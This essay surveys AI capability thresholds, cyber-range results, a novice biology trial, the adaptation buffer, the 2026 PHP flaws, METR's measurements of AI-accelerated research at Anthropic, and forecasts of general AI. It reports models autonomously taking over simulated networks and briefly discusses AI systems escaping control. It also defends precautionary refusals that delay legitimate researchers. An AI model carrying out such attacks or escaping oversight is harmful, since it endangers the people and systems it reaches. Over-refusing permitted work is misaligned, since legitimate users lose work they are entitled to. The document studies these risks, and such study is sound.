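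The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, when they could already do damage from inside the company.

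OpenAI applied both levels to its models in 2026. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated that model as High in February, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI could restrict access without first deciding whether Astra was general AI.

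Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons distinguish known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model might save a skilled team months of work without enabling it to make anything new and far more destructive. Still, much depends on how the company interprets words like "significantly".

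### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, but someone who gets good answers from them may still fail at the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

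The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

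The other results were somewhat better for AI. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps at a higher rate. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

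This result is fairly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It is not evidence about the malicious expert in Transformer's example, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build. No comparable trial has yet tested 2026 models.

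### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to the real activity, since both happen on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network, where one failed step can end the attempt.

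AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model performed significantly better than earlier models on longer attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level challenges. It was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

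A month later AISI tested a newer version. It completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on the first range. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The successes on the second range are better evidence of a change.

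The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results apply more to a small, unmonitored clinic than to a large bank. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also reports the sceptics' point that no catastrophe followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The benchmarks may exaggerate the danger, safeguards may have worked, or criminals may have been slow to use the model, and we cannot tell which from a single launch.

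The two sets of tests support different priorities for different fields. There is direct evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network by itself, but the best evidence on novices in a laboratory shows a modest and uncertain benefit from using a model. A regulator that waited for general AI before responding to either risk would ignore this difference.

### The adaptation buffer

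Toner shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about nonproliferation, but only for some targets. A government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enough computing power to train them. But to keep criminals from getting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the computing power needed for that ability falls.

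Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the staff of water companies, plan how to recover from attacks, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of disease outbreaks. Many of these measures need no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of spread, and Toner's buffer adds a deadline, which is when the ability becomes widely available.

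The release of an open-weight model with the dangerous capability is one reasonable marker for the end of the buffer, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to measurements. Suppose that on 1 January a leading model first shows it can take over weakly defended hospital networks. An open-weight model with the same ability would arrive between May and August. A hospital whose supplier needs twelve months to update its equipment would be ready the following January, after five to eight months of exposure.

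Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: forecast the ability before it appears, and delay its spread. If F is the months of warning before the ability appears, L the open-weight lag and D any deliberate delay, the hospital has

F + L + D

months to prepare. With five months of warning and a three-month delay, it would have 12 to 15 months, which is just enough. The warning is useful only if someone acts on it, however, and the delay requires the cooperation of every developer able to release such a model, including those in other countries.

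The lag is also an average across tests, so the buffer for one ability could be shorter or longer. Thieves could end the buffer early by stealing the original weights. A new technique could suddenly make models already on people's laptops much better at hacking, as Toner acknowledges, and then there would be no buffer.

### What happened to the websites

The PHP flaws of autumn 2026 were a practical test of how defenders use a head start. On 21 October, website operators took their own sites offline, mostly as a precaution, after researchers had used AI to show that two flaws in PHP were exploitable. Later reports that AI had shut down websites around the world are misleading. In a separate event in November, the PHP Foundation released fixes for 18 more flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Researchers had found one of those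 with AI too.

The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the two original flaws in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently some weeks later, also with AI. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Wiz estimates PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites.

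The Week's *PHP* relays a report that PHP's developers had already identified the issue in 2024 but thought it too expensive and difficult to fix. The AI models made it practical to show how someone could exploit it. In Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*, Wiz says that one researcher with AI did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Wiz and OpenAI both sell the kind of technology involved, so they had a reason to emphasise its contribution.

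The PHP developers and their partners had about eight weeks to prepare a fix in private before details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, the day before the planned release. The French cybersecurity agency asked local governments to take their websites down, and the Netherlands suspended its national digital identity service. By Thursday, the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026). No successful mass attacks had followed by 27 October, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, though attackers broke into some systems in the weeks after the leak.

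KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* reports that OpenAI said AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker. That was probably true in August. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix, and also before the public leak. At least one outsider may therefore have known about the flaws while the developers were still working in secret.

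Eight weeks were enough to write a fix, but installing it took much longer. On 19 November, four weeks after the fix was released, more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers still lacked it, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Website owners could not prepare for these particular flaws during the secret period, because a public warning would have helped attackers. But they could have prepared for AI's general ability to find flaws. A government can tell hospitals that AI will soon find many more flaws, and pay for the staff to install fixes quickly, without revealing any specific flaw.

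### Why misuse and progress are hard to separate

The model that found the PHP flaws for Calif could also have helped a criminal who got past its safeguards find them. This makes it difficult to say whether misuse or AI progress is the more urgent danger, because misuse requires both a harmful purpose and the ability to carry it out, and progress increases that ability.

Suppose 1,000 people would like to attack hospital networks but only five have the skill. A new model gives the skill to 2% of the other 995, which raises the number of capable attackers from five to about 25, although nobody has become more malicious. A statistician would probably record all their attacks as misuse, but most of the attackers would have lacked the skill without the new model.

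In such fields, the risk of misuse can't be separated from AI progress, because progress determines how much damage a malicious person can do. Progress can also improve defence. *Daybreak* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its models to find and fix critical flaws in major browsers and operating systems. Whether the overall danger rises or falls depends on who gets the ability first and what they do before others get it. Some misuse, such as voice-cloning fraud, needs no further progress.

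### Who sets the thresholds

The companies that write the thresholds also run most of the tests and interpret the results, and they lose money if they have to withhold a model. They can also change the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

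Defenders can point out that OpenAI applied its highest cyber level to its own flagship model, which is some evidence of good faith, but calling a product dangerously capable can also advertise it. Testing by AISI is a better answer, because an outside body with access to a model can publish a result that its developer dislikes. Such a body still depends on the developer for access, and it has no power over the safeguards unless a government grants it. The framework is therefore a useful design for a public rule but a weak promise when a single company makes it.

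### Thresholds that trigger too late

Testing can begin only once a model exists, and careful tests take time. The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Open-weight models lag about four months behind the leading models, so models as good as those in the trial could have been freely available before anyone outside the project read the results. Testers may also miss an ability that a more skilled user would find later.

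Developers can reduce this problem by taking precautions when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic did the same when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, taking stronger precautions against biological and chemical misuse although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This approach causes more false alarms, in which harmless users, such as vaccine researchers, face refusals and delays. This trade-off seems reasonable when a successful attack could kill thousands, at least for a few months while better tests are under way.

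### Why this approach still needs forecasts

Acting on measured abilities still requires predicting them. A hospital that needs twelve months to prepare for a dangerous AI ability has to begin before tests detect it, so somebody must forecast it. Toner accepts this and wants better forecasts of particular abilities because they give people more time to prepare.

Forecasting an ability a year ahead should be easier than forecasting general AI decades ahead, and people can check the forecast sooner. The record so far is mixed. Before the biology trial, experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, both much too high. In cybersecurity, progress was faster than estimated. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February.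 Two new models then substantially exceeded both trends.

These errors are a reason to prefer what Narayanan and Kapoor call robust policies. A hospital that updates its software faster and tests its backups would be safer from ordinary criminals even if attackers' tools improved more slowly than expected. OpenAI recommends giving hospitals, water utilities and local governments hands-on help from security specialists as well as access to defensive AI. The regulator with thirty new staff might sensibly start by finding out which local services take longest to install a fix, since those services have to start preparing first.

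Society can also adapt only so fast. Toner is pessimistic about its chances if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. The date of general AI would then matter again, because a fast enough advance could use up every buffer at once.

Buffers help against criminals because criminals usually get an ability months after its developer does. She does not claim that buffers would work against loss of control. A system that escaped its developer would already have the ability, and the rest of society might have no time to prepare.

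## What capability measurements say about how soon

How much warning defenders get depends on how quickly models improve. Researchers who measure this mostly agree that progress sped up in 2024. They are less sure whether it sped up again in the past year, and whether AI's help with AI research was the reason.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon from a collection of computer tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt the tasks, so METR knows roughly how long each one takes, and then models attempt them. A model usually completes nearly all the tasks that take people a few minutes and fails more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline. If m is the time a task takes a person and H is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

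P(success) = 1 / (1 + (m/H)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls. When m equals H, the model succeeds half the time.

METR put H at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so it still failed often on tasks much shorter than 12 hours. Together, those figures imply that b is about 0.6 and that the model has a 17% chance of completing a task that takes a person 167 hours, roughly a working month. METR had no tasks nearly that long to test this on.

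Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters extend them with

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic are close to four months. The table applies each rate to both of Opus 4.6's horizons, and assumes that they grow equally fast.

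| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

The doubling time matters much more than the starting value. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 20% shorter, the dates in the first row would move by only a month. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 moves them by one to two years.

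One argument for a slower rate is that reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward its successes, becomes harder to scale up as it takes a larger share of compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can multiply that amount by ten and raise the total by only 9%, but once it uses half, the same increase would make the total five and a half times as large. The essay still gives a median of three years to general AI.

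A model with a one-month horizon would not necessarily be general AI. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to grade, whereas an employee's month includes finding out what a client wants and persuading colleagues to change a plan. METR's human times also came from people who were new to each task, and an employee who knew the company's code might finish much faster. Scores on software tasks are also very weak evidence about how well a model could do other jobs, such as nursing or electrical work.

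METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it described its June figures as not robust. People may therefore still not know after January 2027 whether the faster trend held. To find out, METR would need many month-long tasks and skilled people willing to spend a month on each.

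### The capability index and saturated benchmarks

A capability index combines many tests, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. The usual method is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses a version with two parameters per question in an index of mathematical ability. If θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, the chance of a correct answer is

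P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. Two models can then be compared even if they were given different tests, as long as enough other models were given both tests.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leading score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the leading score's growth to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October of that year. Both roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step before they answer. Since September 2024 the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year, and the latest year was only slightly faster. Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about half a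 year's progress.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. A recent example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. This is strong evidence that models can solve hard problems with definite answers, but much weaker evidence that they can decide which problems are worth solving or do a job where nobody has written out the questions for them.

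Saturation can also hide progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez reports METR's point that mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In late November Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and no benchmark score could have risen enough to reflect a proof like that.

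OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The company has published its own record and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity doesn't rely on a list of questions that models could eventually all answer, but it is hard to translate into any particular ability. If companies measured it only after pre-training, they would also miss any abilities that reinforcement learning added later.

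### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The public index covers only models that companies have released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers models that Anthropic had not released. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The material they saw included benchmark scores, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, according to the list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

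METR's main public result, based on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, is that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three recent models that were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

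Outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's capability index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and only a few results link it to the public index, according to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty within one method of analysing the scores. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other statistical methods, dropped some benchmarks or left out some models. Rodriguez adds that almost every version gave an estimate near two, so 1.1 seems to be an outlier.

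The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress would have to slow once it reached the front, because it could no longer copy methods that others had already found. But if its rivals had trained for the tests, Anthropic's own trend might be the better guide to real ability.

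METR's overall judgement that the pace of progress had roughly doubled also drew on evidence it could not publish. After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported this as something researchers "estimate", which makes the guess sound firmer than it was.

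The public evidence for the 80% is mostly about timing. The faster trend started around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A burst of hiring or a new source of data might have started it, but METR doubted that either could have kept it going for a year. One researcher told METR that the company found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Even so, METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% therefore applies to October 2026, not to the whole year.

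METR said it might have overstated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 had been unusually slow. It said it might also have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes lagged behind models' effects in the real world.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from a full report of about 100 pages, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should for a question this important. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable excuse for hiding the methods from rivals, but a weaker one for hiding them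 from a regulator, who could read the report in confidence.

### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the policy does not equate doubling the pace of progress with doubling researchers' productivity.

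METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in a May review, which found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small, too coarse and poorly framed. The report had also missed the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see.

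In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

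METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In late October, it warned investors in its stock-market listing documents that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it did not think had met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner rightly sees no contradiction,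 since one statement concerns a single model and the other a trend. But Anthropic did not specify which future models, or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Acting on expectations makes sense here because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research that caused it. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Anthropic's policy now calls for recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. McCandlish promised a report on the company's analysis within weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that today's AI could not build its successor without human involvement but might be able to in the near future.

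### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's findings into a forecast within five days. They wanted to publish quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They estimate that AI is making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is about what one gets by taking METR's measured pace of 1.9 and crediting AI with 80% of the increase:

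1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

A speed-up of 1.7 puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
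|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use researcher Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
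| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In the first row, only one of the two dates allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters. In the fourth row, the December date assumes that the staff reports are accurate, and the July date assumes that AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago and has produced all of the speed-up since then.

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their closest equivalent to general AI, will arrive before 2028.

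The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use the same few months of data from one company, and an error in those data would affect all of those methods. The dates also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 99% by the middle of 2027. Two points are not enough to tell which curve is right, and the last few per cent may contain the hardest work.

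The February 2027 date is the weakest. The AI Futures Model simulates many futures under different assumptions about quantities such as the returns to research. The forecasters discarded every run that did not reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 and took the median date of the rest. But in August, even their most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of that speed-up below 4%. The remaining runs are therefore extreme cases from a model that had just failed. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI mainly assists people. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

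The forecasters admit that their model failed and do not yet know why. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the shortest timelines in the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. A forecast that moves this far after one report should have wide error bars, though the failure may mean that progress is too fast for the model to capture.

All of these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and small slowdowns have already begun. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research on its successor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The company recently finished three internal models within about four months, so the longer wait could exceed the gap between one model and the next. Other companies may not wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.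 If there were no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, people would disagree about whether the forecast had been wrong or the slowdown had worked.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam questioned whether anything had changed. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The public capability index partly supports him, as it has risen steadily since 2024 and shows nothing like a doubling in the past year. But he wrote before METR's assessment and could use only public information. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included.

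Some apparent accelerations come from adding companies' revenues together. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's, even if neither company sped up. Whether the acceleration is real depends on whether Anthropic can sustain tenfold growth now that it is large.

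The philosopher Toby Ord has the most specific objection to METR's acceleration estimate of 1.9. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. A trend line drawn through that jump is steeper than the progress on either side of it. Allowing for this, Ord gets about 1.4.

Anthropic's own figures make this plausible. The company had fitted a line to its earlier models' scores that rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. At 1.9 times the old pace, scores would rise about 26 points in a year. Subtracting a 5.8-point jump leaves about 20 points, or about 1.5 times the old pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part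 Anthropic did not redact. This may well be true, but readers cannot see the other evidence and would have to take it on trust. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence than test scores. Anthropic employees using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal Slack polls. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI on their own projects thought it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer than they did without it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

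Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) listed some possible reasons. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may use it for small programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, or simply because they enjoy using it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier claim of fourfold productivity, and guesses that AI had the same effect as staff working about 1.55 times as fast.

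In its July note, METR also guesses that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. If progress rose with productivity along a simple power curve through that point, a 12-fold gain would make progress about four times as fast, which is above the upper figure of three that METR considered plausible. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or computing power limits progress more than METR assumed.

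Whether faster research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research output by g, because better AI does more of the research, and that the next doubling needs k times as much research as the last. The next doubling then takes

k / g

times as long as the one before. If g is 2 and k is 1.5, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. On paper an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, so some physical limit would have to intervene. But if a shortage of computing power for experiments holds g down to 1.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and there is no explosion.

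*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR research note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses whether the feedback could sustain itself. No one has measured k and g well enough to settle the question. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic within a year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A speed-up of 1.9 is also possible whether or not the feedback sustains itself. AI could have raised the pace of research once and then met diminishing returns, in which case Anthropic would be improving faster than before but not accelerating further.

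Much also depends on how quickly AI improves at work that is hard to grade. A company can check automatically whether a program runs faster, and can give a model millions of attempts at it, but it may need months to learn whether a new research direction was a good one. If AI improves much more slowly at choosing research directions, it could do nearly all of a laboratory's coding while people still decided what to build. Simple extrapolations of AI's research taste rest on the assumption that this gap will close at the predicted time.

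LeCun's and Marcus's doubts about current methods are harder to test against any of these trends. If language models lack something necessary for general intelligence, their scores could keep rising on benchmarks that don't require it. AI's recent results in mathematics make Marcus's claim that neural networks cope badly with unfamiliar problems harder to defend, but mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because software can check formal proofs. Forecasters could more easily take sceptics' views into account if sceptics named a task that current methods should still fail at in 2028, and METR then measured performance on it.

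## What surveys and forecasting panels say, and how accurate they have been

Forecasts like the AI Futures Project's depend on a few people's judgement about which trend to extend and how far. Surveys and panels collect the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people. Their medians for general AI range from 2028 to 2116, largely because the questions and respondents differ. Some of the same groups' short-range forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

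### Who expects general AI, and when

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The remaining respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That date had barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2059), then moved much earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

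Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, when general AI would arrive. The experts and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, or about 20% without the assumption.

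Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must also pass a harder conversation test, write programs, answer questions across many academic subjects and assemble a model car. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed median forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

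Two smaller surveys are useful for comparison. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to make forecasts for 2025 and to say when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses their answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

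| Source | Who answered, and when | What had to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| | | Machines that could do the same for every occupation | 2116 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
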